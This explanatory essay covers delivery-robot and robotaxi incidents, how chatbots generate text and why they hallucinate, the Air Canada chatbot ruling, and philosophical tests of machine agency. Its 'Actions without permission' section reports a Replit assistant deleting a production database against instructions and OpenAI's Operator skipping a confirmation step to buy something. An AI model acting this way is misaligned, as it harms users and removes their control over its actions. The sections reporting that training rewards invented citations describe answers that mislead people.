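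A stopped robot can also block the way. If a robot 60 centimetres wide halts in the middle of a pavement 1.5 metres wide, it leaves 45 centimetres on each side, too little for a wheelchair. A wheelchair user then has to wait, turn back or go into the road. Within days of Chaney's collision, someone filmed another Serve robot blocking a fire engine responding to a call in Hollywood. Robots have also blocked ambulances, according to The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first*.

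A planner could reduce this harm by accounting for the risks of stopping. For example, the robot could move to the edge of the pavement before it stops, or finish crossing the road. This is harder than cutting power to the wheels, because the robot has to keep making correct decisions after detecting a problem.

The obstruction is worse when many robots stop together. One Monday morning in late summer 2026, several Coco robots leaving their Chicago station changed route at the same time and clogged the pavement. Coco told ABC7 Los Angeles that the cause was a "deployment error" (*Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). This was a correlated failure, and a pedestrian who could have squeezed past one robot might not have been able to get past the group.

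### When a robot moves at the wrong moment

In September 2023, a Starship robot at Arizona State University abruptly changed direction and knocked down an employee. It began to drive away, then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground, according to the police report in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered 'Promo Codes' to Apologize*. Trudy Perez, who was 73 at the time, is now suing Starship. She alleges in her complaint that the robot crossed in front of her and backed into her leg as she tried to walk behind it, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong*.

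Software that failed to detect a person behind the robot could cause such a collision, and so could a human operator. Perez's lawyers allege that a remote operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. Starship disputes liability and argues that she contributed to her own injuries, according to Kurir's *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene*. A record of the commands the robot received would help show whether an operator steered it into her.

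A Serve robot also stopped and started again before a Waymo car hit it in Los Angeles on December 27, 2024. In Waymo's account to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the robot was crossing a street against a red pedestrian signal and stopped in the road. The car began to turn right, the robot moved again, and the car hit it at 4 miles an hour.

According to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024), Serve said that a remote supervisor was controlling the robot, as was the company's practice at intersections. Waymo said that its software had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object, and that it drives more cautiously around pedestrians. The label was accurate but may have been a poor basis for predicting the robot's movement, because most inanimate objects that have stopped stay where they are.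 Waymo reported that both machines were damaged, while TechCrunch reported that neither was.

A robot's low speed does little to protect people who swerve or brake to avoid it. On October 26, 2026, a Starship robot entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that up to nine people were injured.

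Aaviksoo said darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the robot's system, and that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from its position. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports that he also said the lack of approaching vehicles may have influenced its decision to cross. If so, the robot misread the signal and detected no traffic that could have corrected the mistake. The city's transport company said the robot left the scene. Aaviksoo replied that his staff had moved it to the kerb, where it waited for about ten minutes.

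A cyclist in Jersey City says he suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone in October 2025 when an Avride robot cut across his path, and he plans to sue. 이 (2026), in *배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고*, contrasts his account with Avride's statements on its website that ultrasonic sensors stop the robot at once if an object appears and that it never collides with people. Even an instant stop wouldn't prevent a crash if the robot were already in front of the cyclist's wheel. Avride acknowledged the incident but declined to discuss the details during legal proceedings.

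### One collision in a million miles

After one of its robots crashed into a bus shelter, Coco said its robots had never "collided with a structure like this" in more than one million miles of deliveries. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* quotes Hansen calling the crash "rare" and "isolated". Even if Coco's count is correct, a single crash gives only a rough idea of how often such crashes happen.

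Suppose that such collisions occur independently at a steady average of *r* per million miles. The chance of seeing none in a million miles is *e*^(−*r*), and the chance of seeing exactly one is *r* × *e*^(−*r*). A 95 percent confidence interval leaves out rates so low that even one collision would be surprising, and rates so high that only one would be. Each end allows a 2.5 percent chance:

*lower end: 1 − e^(−r) = 0.025, so r is about 0.03*

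*upper end: e^(−r) × (1 + r) = 0.025, so r is about 5.6*

Coco's record is therefore compatible with anywhere from one such collision every 40 million miles to one every 180,000. Waymo's figures imply about 180 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, which is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 15 percent if the count is accurate.

Coco's claim covers only collisions with "a structure like this", which leaves out people, bicycles and vehicles, and the company chose that category after the crash. If the million miles include the period when remote drivers steered the robots, they are weaker evidence about the present software. Coco and Serve together covered nearly 30,000 miles in Chicago in 2025, so few of the million miles can have come from there that year.

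The two companies reported only a handful of safety incidents to the city that year. Dividing that total by miles wouldn't give a useful injury rate, because the reports cover a mixture of events. One concerned a Coco robot that someone recovered from a canal, and another involved three Serve robots that had been flipped. A man also told the Chicago Tribune that he had needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot. If there were five incidents, the combined rate would be about 170 per million miles, far above even the upper end for shelter collisions.

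Public records are too incomplete to provide one. NHTSA's files include the 2024 collision because Waymo reported it, but there appears to be no comparable national file of cases where robots hit pedestrians or block wheelchairs. The AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics* page lists three incidents but not Chaney's collision, even though his video had more than 26 million views. Estonia's transport authority had registered no robot accidents with casualties by the week of the Tallinn crash, but one of its officials said that some might have gone unreported.

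A useful record would give each company's miles by city, with autonomous and remotely driven miles counted separately. It would list every collision or injury, including those caused by someone avoiding a robot. It would also give the number of human interventions, since Serve's claim to have cut them by a third means little without the starting figure. Obstruction needs its own measure, such as how often and for how long a robot blocks a pavement or crossing, because a collision count would miss a robot that traps a wheelchair user for five minutes.

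## How a chatbot answers and acts, and where it goes wrong

Unlike a self-driving car, which chooses a path through traffic, a chatbot chooses text. Its language model produces an answer one short piece at a time. If software connects the model to tools, some of that text becomes an instruction to look up a booking or pay out money. The same kind of mistake can therefore lead to a wrong answer or a wrong payment.

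### One token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. The model runs again on the longer text. The process stops when the software picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

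Suppose a shop's chatbot has written "You can return this within", and the only serious candidates for the next token are "30", "90" and "14", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The usual method raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

*probability of "30" = e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11 = 67 percent*

The same sum gives "90" a probability of 24 percent and "14" a probability of 9 percent. If the software picks at random in these proportions, about one customer in four will read that the limit is 90 days. A developer can make the software always pick the most probable token, but if the shop's real limit is 14 days, every customer will then get the same wrong answer. The calculation doesn't use the shop's policy unless someone has put the policy into the text. Once "90" is in the text, the model will probably produce sentences that fit it, such as one that gives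 a deadline three months away.

A trained neural network produces the scores, just as one produces a self-driving car's list of objects. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes, and that its developers don't understand how it does most of what it does. An engineer therefore can't find out why the chatbot wrote "90" by looking up a line of code.

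Tokens also help explain some mistakes that look absurd. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. A model may receive that word as the four chunks D, EEP, SEE and K, so it doesn't get each letter separately. DeepSeek-R1, a "reasoning" model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter. This put the letters into the text it used for its next step, and it reached the correct answer, 1.

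### From text predictor to assistant

Developers train a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust it to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It might follow a customer's question with an answer or with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Post-training makes the model behave like an assistant. Developers usually start by training it on example conversations with good replies. People then compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer, and the developers adjust the model to make replies like the preferred ones more likely. For mathematics and programming, software can often check the result and reward the model only when the result is correct.

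Post-training removes many errors, including common misconceptions that a base model picks up from the web, but training on human preferences can introduce others. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how people who rate replies often prefer a confident, fluent one to a hedged one. A plausible made-up answer can then earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance, especially if the rater has no time to check it.

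Post-training may also weaken a base model's calibration. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 answers a 70 percent probability of being right, about 70 of them will be right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (the reward-based part of post-training) and less so afterwards.

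### One refund, from request to payment

After post-training, the model still produces only text. To let it act, a developer lists the available tools in the model's input, with the format for calling each one. When the model writes a call in that format, the harness, the ordinary code around the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model keeps no memory between runs, so the harness must also supply a record of everything that has happened so far. Whether or not this loop amounts to agency, the text the model writes can move money if one of the tools makes payments.

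An invented airline refunds tickets in full within 24 hours of purchase and deducts $75 from later refunds. At 2 p.m. on March 3, a customer in Vancouver tells the airline's language-model agent that she bought a $420 ticket yesterday, her plans have changed, and she wants her money back.

The agent first searches the airline's documents for the refund policy, and might find last year's version or the rule for another type of fare. The model might also skip the search and produce a rule from its training, which probably included the policies of dozens of airlines. The customer's wording can also affect whether the agent succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". The paper tests for this by rewording instructions without changing their meaning.

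Next, the agent looks up the booking. If it miscopies one character of the reference, it may find nothing, or another customer's ticket. The booking system can also time out, or return dates in a new format after an update. Rabanser and colleagues create such problems on purpose, then divide the agent's success rate with the problem by its rate without it. An agent that normally completes 80 of 100 tasks, but only 60 when its tools sometimes fail, scores 0.75 for coping with faults.

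Suppose both lookups succeed, and the booking record gives the time of purchase as 17:30 on March 2. The agent must then decide how much to refund. The airline's computers record times in UTC, and 17:30 UTC was 9:30 a.m. in Vancouver. The customer therefore wrote 28.5 hours after buying the ticket and should get $345. If the model treats 17:30 as Vancouver time, it will calculate 20.5 hours and approve the full $420. In that case, the policy and the record are both correct, and the model makes the error when it compares them.

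The agent then calls the payment tool, which may time out after sending the money. If the agent treats the timeout as a failure and calls again, the customer receives two refunds. Engineers can prevent this by attaching a unique number to each refund, so the payment system ignores a repeated request. Finally, the model writes to the customer, and this message can be wrong even if every earlier step was right. For example, it might confirm a refund that the payment system rejected.

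An early error is hard to undo because the harness keeps it in the text. Once the model has written that 20.5 hours have passed, it will probably rely on that number in later steps instead of working it out again. Ordinary code can stop some of these mistakes. A payment tool that calculates the elapsed time itself could block any payment over $345, whatever the model had written, but it would not detect that the agent had looked up the wrong customer.

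### Why models invent answers

Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood from a language model a "hallucination". Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of them wrong, because his birthday is in the autumn.

One explanation for chatbots' false answers has two parts, one for each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns patterns, but some facts don't follow any. A model can master spelling because it is regular enough, but it can't work out a person's date of birth from their name. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares this to training software on photographs of pets. With enough examples, the software can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to work out a new pet's birthday from a photograph.

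To make the argument precise, Kalai and colleagues relate writing true statements to the task of recognising them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random. The model sorts them by whether the probability it gives each one is above a set threshold. They then prove that

*share of errors when writing ≥ 2 × share of errors when sorting − correction terms*

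The corrections are small if the model is well calibrated and wrong statements far outnumber right ones, as they do for birthdays. A model that missorted 10 percent of the statements would then write errors at least about 20 percent of the time. The result holds even if the training text contains no mistakes.

Researchers can estimate a model's error rate on facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, from its training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The estimate uses Alan Turing's method for working out how much a sample has missed. When many items appear only once, many more probably don't appear at all. A calibrated model asked for one of those missing birthdays can produce a date in the right form, but it has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

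The second part of the explanation is that post-training doesn't remove these inventions because most tests of language models reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, though its scoring guide might still rate "I don't know" below an answer containing inventions.

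They propose that each test announce a confidence threshold, *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, then

*expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90 percent, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. A model that is 80 percent likely to be right would lose one point on average by answering, so it scores better by declining. If it were 95 percent likely to be right, it would gain half a point on average by answering.

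OpenAI acknowledges that a test score doesn't change a model by itself. Developers want their models to rank highly, so they train them in ways that raise the score. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which had a stake in how its own models' errors were explained. The paper has since passed peer review and appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

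### Is the cause the scoring or the design?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, object that changes to scoring can't remove the cause. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, captures associations between words and has no access to the world the words describe. Where its training text is thin, it produces whatever continues the pattern. A low probability for a token means that the token rarely appeared in such a context, not that the model recognises its own ignorance. On this view, "I don't know" is another pattern, and the model has no proper basis for producing it at the right moment.

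One proposed remedy for false answers is a separate program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks any answer that fails. In its developers' experiments, the program prevented every false answer. It is useful where a reliable database exists, such as an airline's booking records, but many of the questions people ask chatbots have answers that no such database contains.

The objection is stronger against the idea that better scoring would be enough than as a claim about what models contain. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* describes how Anthropic researchers traced the computations inside a Claude model and found a default circuit for declining to answer. Other features switch this circuit off when the question concerns something familiar. The model can invent an answer when a name is familiar enough to switch off the circuit but the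 model has not learned the detail in question. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. So models do carry some signal of what they have and haven't learned, though it is sometimes wrong.

The same paper also addresses a mathematical objection, a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer questions from a fixed list, use a calculator for arithmetic, and say "I don't know" to everything else. The two claims are compatible if declining to answer doesn't count as an error. But few people would use a chatbot that declined to answer nearly every question, so the practical problem is how many good answers a developer must give up to avoid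 the bad ones.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the incentive explanation by putting 900 questions about law, science and medicine to openly available models at several stages of training. Invented citations rose from 4.8 percent in base models to 56.7 percent after post-training. Asking for citations sharply increased invention in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

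These results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring program on the surface features of citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. The program scored the post-trained output higher 86 percent of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

Naboulsi also included some questions whose correct source was real but obscure, and others that had no correct source. A model is unlikely to produce the right citation for either, so a difference between them might separate lack of knowledge from the effect of rewards. Before collecting any data, he predicted that post-training would increase invention most where the incentive to invent was greatest, but it didn't. Post-trained models may also be better at following instructions, including an instruction to supply citations they don't have. His verdict on whether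 rewards are responsible is "possibly, but not proven". To settle it, researchers would have to change the reward during training and compare the resulting models.

### How often they invent answers

There is no single hallucination rate, because the result depends on the questions and on what one divides by. One common test is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the company explains that it grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and estimates that about 3 percent of the questions are themselves faulty. OpenAI's 2025 results for two of its models show why the third category matters:

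| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would put o4-mini ahead. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 on 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. Nobody had told the models about such a penalty, and they might have answered differently if they had known. But gpt-5-thinking-mini, the newer model, gave about a third as many wrong answers and only two fewer correct ones. This is good evidence that developers can greatly reduce made-up answers without waiting for a model that knows everything.

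More recent progress has been uneven. The technology site Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57 percent of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis. That was the highest score any model had achieved, but GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was nearly 90 percent. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so out of 100 questions GPT-5.5 got 57 right, got roughly 38 wrong and declined about 5. By the same measure, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA was 99 percent and gpt-5-thinking-mini's was 33 percent, but the two tests use different questions, so their rates can't safely be compared directly.

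Both tests concentrate on facts that many models get wrong, so these figures will overstate the error rate for someone who asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis. Naboulsi's 56.7 percent needs similar care because his models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, with 8 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Letting a model search for information helps but doesn't solve the problem. Naboulsi cites an earlier study that found invented material in 17 to 33 percent of answers from commercial legal research tools, even though they search a database of cases before answering. If a search finds nothing useful, ordinary right-or-wrong scoring still favours a guess. Search also doesn't prevent errors such as the miscounted Ds, where the model already has all the information it needs.

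### Air Canada's bereavement fares

The best-known legal case about a chatbot's answer may not involve a language model. On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. But the words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page that said the airline would not consider requests after travel.

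Moffatt paid $1,630.36 in Canadian dollars for two flights and applied for the reduction within days. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

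Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. "Agent" here has its legal sense of a person who acts on behalf of someone else. Law firm accounts such as McMillan's *A Word of Caution* report that the airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. But in the ruling, those are the tribunal member's words for what the airline was suggesting "in effect". He called it "a remarkable submission" and noted that the airline had not explained why it believed it could avoid liability.

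The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website and held that it did not matter whether information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It also rejected the suggestion that Moffatt should have followed the link, because a customer has no reason to trust one part of a company's site more than another. The tribunal could therefore assign responsibility without deciding whether a chatbot can act in any deeper sense.

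Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the reply could easily have been a fixed text that someone wrote incorrectly or forgot to update. If so, every customer who asked the same question would have received the same wrong answer, whereas a language model that invented the rule might have given the next customer a different one. The ruling is good evidence about who pays for a chatbot's mistakes, but we can't learn much from it about why language models make them.

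Rabanser and colleagues cite a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses advice that was illegal to follow. The airline could repay the money Moffatt lost, but a business owner who follows illegal advice may break the law and harm employees or customers, and a corrected answer can't undo that. In both cases, a person had to act on the chatbot's answer before any harm occurred.

### Actions without permission

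Language-model agents remove that intermediate step. Rabanser and colleagues also cite a 2025 incident in which an AI assistant from Replit, which provides software for writing and running programs, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A production database holds the live data of a working service, so deleting it may erase users' records or leave them unable to use the service until someone restores a copy.

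The assistant's input included the prohibition, so missing information doesn't explain the failure. To a language model, a prohibition is more input text, which normally makes the forbidden action much less likely. But the model may still write the command, and if it has permission to delete data, the harness will run it. A developer can protect the data more reliably by withholding that permission or by letting the agent work only on a copy of the database.

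Rabanser and colleagues report that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf, bypassed the confirmation step and made a purchase without the user's approval. In the refund example, the equivalent error would occur between deciding and paying. Even if Operator chose the product the user wanted, it was wrong to buy it without approval. If a model has to judge when to ask for approval, that safeguard can fail for the same reasons as any other output. A payment system that waits for the user to click doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

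In 2026, agents under test at several laboratories also acted on outside systems without authorisation.

An average success rate says little about faults like these, because an agent could complete its task and break a rule on the way. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure how often an agent violates its constraints and how serious the violations are, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high:

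*safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity*

An agent that makes a minor violation in 4 out of 100 tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that deletes a production database in 1 out of 100. Rabanser and colleagues also report frequency and severity separately, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability score because good results elsewhere could hide a rare catastrophe.

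## Agency judged by what a system does

When Replit's assistant deleted a live database, most people would have said that the assistant did it. Three tests can be used to decide whether that is more than a figure of speech. They depend on how a system behaves and what causes the behaviour, not on whether it thinks or feels.

### Predicting a system from beliefs and desires

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance means applying the laws of physics. The design stance means relying on how the thing is supposed to work, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing its circuitry. The intentional stance means working out what the thing ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act rationally. A chess player who expects a computer to take her undefended queen is using the intentional stance,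 because she can't follow the program's calculations.

Dennett calls something an "intentional system" if the intentional stance, which attributes beliefs and desires to it, is useful for predicting its behavior. Attributing them has to predict better than the alternatives do. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes him as setting aside whether any computer could be conscious and concluding that some computers "undeniably are" intentional systems.

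A robotaxi usually counts as an agent when judged by what it does, because people can predict its behavior by assuming that it has goals. If one has stopped behind a delivery van, a driver waiting behind it can assume that it wants to get past and predict that it will pull out when the oncoming lane clears. To make the same prediction from the car's design, she would need to know the weights in its planner.

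The stance predicted the cars' behavior less accurately around school buses. Anyone who assumed that the cars wanted to obey the law and believed a bus had stopped for children would have expected them to remain stopped, but some drove on. One can correct the prediction by assuming instead that the cars believed they were in the bus's way and wanted to move out of it. This fits what they did, but it comes from Waymo's account of the software fault, and someone who has read that account is already predicting from the design.

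A belief chosen after the event can make almost any behaviour look rational, so new cases are a fairer test. If the cars "believed" they were in the way, they should have stayed put more often when stopped where they couldn't obstruct the bus, such as on the opposite side of a wide road. Cars that had simply failed to recognise a school bus would have passed it from either side. An observer could check which pattern occurred without seeing any code. Even so, an engineer who knew about the faulty release would probably have predicted this failure better than someone who reasoned from beliefs and desires.

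Delivery robots can be treated the same way. One that drives into clean glass behaves as if it wants to reach the other side and believes that nothing is in the way. Mark Chaney thought the robot in West Hollywood was blocking him on purpose. A robot doing that would follow him if he turned back, while one that only wanted to get past and kept misjudging his path would carry on without him. But when a remote operator is driving, as in Coco's shelter crash, the operator's beliefs and desires are the ones that help predict what the robot will do.

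A chatbot whose answer changes when a customer rewords the question is a harder case. It might handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan". If it understood the request and wanted to carry it out, the wording shouldn't matter. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) notes that language models may adapt to incidental features of a prompt, and he is more willing to attribute agency to systems that adapt robustly in pursuit of coherent goals. He treats this condition as essentially equivalent to Dennett's, so sensitivity to wording is evidence against a chatbot's agency under both.

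The intentional stance means predicting what a system will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it. How much its success counts as evidence of agency depends on how well a rival method predicts the same behavior. Suppose 100 customers ask a chatbot for a cancellation, and it succeeds with all 80 who use the word "cancel" but only 5 of the 20 who phrase the request differently. Someone who takes the intentional stance and expects the chatbot to understand everyone will be right 85 times. Someone who expects it to succeed only when the word "cancel" appears will be right 95 times. If the chatbot had succeeded with 18 of the 20, the intentional stance would have given 98 correct predictions and the one-word rule 82.

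The rule works only for cancellations, however, while the intentional stance also gives sensible predictions when someone asks the same chatbot to shorten a letter. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the stance is practically indispensable for language models, because they can learn from feedback and seem to possess concepts. Part of the stance's advantage is that the alternatives are so poor, since nobody can predict a chatbot's answer by following billions of computations. If researchers found a better method, the chatbot would apparently stop being an agent even though it had not changed.

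In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. He argues that they would still miss something "perfectly objective", the patterns in human behaviour that can be described only in terms of beliefs and desires. On this view, a better theory of neural networks wouldn't remove a chatbot's agency if its behaviour really had such a pattern. A chatbot that responds correctly to "cancel" but not "end" fits the pattern only partly, and it is hard to say how many such gaps would rule out agency.

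### Changing the effect of an action

Under the intentional stance, whether a system counts as an agent depends on comparing predictions, and the result can change with the observer's knowledge. An experiment on the system would avoid that problem. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents roughly as systems that would change their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. Their simplest example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as a designed plug would, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

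Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chances of getting the cheese are

*setting off right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70*

*setting off left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30*

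The mouse should set off right. Now suppose an experimenter makes the ice worse, so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four instead of one in four. The mouse now does better by setting off left, because it will usually slip right. A real mouse could learn this over repeated trials, because its behaviour depends on what its actions achieve. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would have done just as well on the original ice, but it would keep turning right after the change.

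Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure for finding agents. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, such as the ice or where the cheese is placed, and gives the system a chance to learn about each change. If the system's rule for choosing then changes, it is making a decision. The procedure can also distinguish a goal from a means. If the cheese turned up at random, regardless of where the mouse went, the ice would no longer affect the mouse's choice, so the mouse's position is only a means to the cheese.

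Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat alone as an agent, because it does not adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the unit on at 19.5 degrees, the room would get colder, and the temperature would never reach the 20.5 degrees at which the thermostat switches the unit off. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

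Most systems trained by reinforcement learning get a similar result under this test. The training process counts as an agent because it would have produced different behaviour in a different environment, but the finished program generally doesn't, because it no longer learns.

Much the same applies to a robotaxi between software updates. If its brakes grip less than expected on a wet road, the control software can press harder, but its rule already included that response. The school buses were a change of the relevant kind, because moving out of the way does not help a school bus as it helps a city bus. A car would not have learned the difference by meeting more school buses, and the cars changed only when Waymo sent them new software. The car therefore passes the test only when it is considered together with Waymo's engineers and training process.

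A delivery robot that drives itself fails the causal test for the same reason. After the Chicago crashes, the companies had to change how their robots approach bus shelters. A human operator passes the test easily, so a remote-controlled robot is part of an agent while someone is driving it.

A language-model agent is harder to classify. Suppose the airline's payment tool starts to read amounts in cents. The agent requests 345 for a customer who should get $345, and the tool pays her $3.45 and reports the amount. That report goes into the model's text, so the model may respond by requesting the missing 34,155 cents. For the next customer owed the same amount in that session, it may request 34,500 from the start. It has then adapted to a change in what its action does, without being retrained. If the harness starts the next session with an empty record, the agent will go back to requesting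 345.

The model's rule never changed, only the text it received. The mouse's brain also has a fixed way of learning, and each choice follows from what it experienced in earlier trials, so if experience counts merely as input, the mouse fails as well. It seems more reasonable to treat each refund like one of the mouse's trials, in which case the agent passes for as long as its text lasts. To test whether a particular agent adapts, a developer could change the tool, report the result of each payment to the agent, and count how many refunds go wrong before its requests change. The test needs these reports because even a human clerk would fail without them.

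Even a chatbot without tools can adapt in this way. Kenton and colleagues point out that people are easy to test because one can tell them that their actions will have a different effect. A user can do the same with a chatbot. If she says her reader understands only French, it will usually switch to French, because the reader would not understand an answer in English.

*Agency from a causal perspective*, a later essay by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues that shares three authors with *Discovering Agents*, treats adaptation as a matter of degree. Systems differ in how quickly and how well they adapt, to how wide a range of changes, and to how many different goals. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. The essay places language models at the top of Dennett's scale, among agents that learn from others, because people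 can teach them things in a prompt.

A system that corrects its mistakes quickly may not retain the corrections. A language-model agent might correct its refunds within seconds, but the correction may disappear when the conversation ends. Almost three months passed between the Waymo software release that introduced the school-bus fault and the correction of the last car, but that correction stays in every car.

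### Five dimensions of agency

Both tests can produce a yes or a no, which hides differences like these. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system by its position on five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness.* At the minimal level, a system seeks certain states in many situations and restores them after a disturbance. At a high level, it represents how good different outcomes would be and which actions lead to them, then picks the action with the best expected result.
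- *Autonomy.* A minimally autonomous system starts its own behaviour. A highly autonomous one also learns enough about the world to develop goals that its designer did not give it.
- *Efficacy*, or direct effect on the world. A system has none if a person must act on its output, low efficacy if it acts under human supervision, and high efficacy if it acts successfully on the physical world without help or monitoring.
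- *Planning.* The minimal level is a learned sensitivity to the value of a step that is useful only because of what it makes possible later. Higher levels involve coherent plans over longer periods.
- *Intentionality*, or acting for reasons. It is enough that a system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. Consciousness is not part of the definition.

A system needs at least minimal goal-directedness to be an agent, so Dung excludes a pocket calculator, which doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state. He also judges that language models without added tools lack even minimal autonomy and efficacy. The other placements in this table apply his definitions to the systems as their makers and regulators describe them.

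| Dimension | Self-driving car | Delivery robot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High if its planner compares predicted outcomes, as in the delivery-van example | At least minimal: it keeps heading for an address when something blocks its path | Minimal: a goal of accurate text prediction helps to predict it, and with tools it may retry failed steps |
| Autonomy | Minimal: it drives without a prompt for each move, but does not develop new goals | Minimal when it drives itself, for the same reason; less when a supervisor drives | None without tools, because it waits for a prompt; borderline with tools, because it continues alone once started |
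| Direct effect on the world | Low but close to high: it steers itself, with occasional help from remote workers | Low: it carries the order itself, but people supervise and sometimes take over | None without tools, because a reader must act on the answer; low with tools, because it can change accounts itself |
| Long-term planning | Minimal at most: it can wait now in order to pass later, but only learned planning counts, and engineers write some of its rules | Minimal at most: it plans a path round people, but engineers wrote much of Serve's navigation by hand | Very limited without tools, because little carries over between conversations; at least minimal with tools, because it looks up a booking in order to pay a refund |
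| Acting for reasons | Not shown: it holds information about the road, but has no known ability to examine its reasons | Not shown: it holds information about the pavement, with the same gap | Uncertain: it can write down reasons and revise them, but they may not be what produced its answer |

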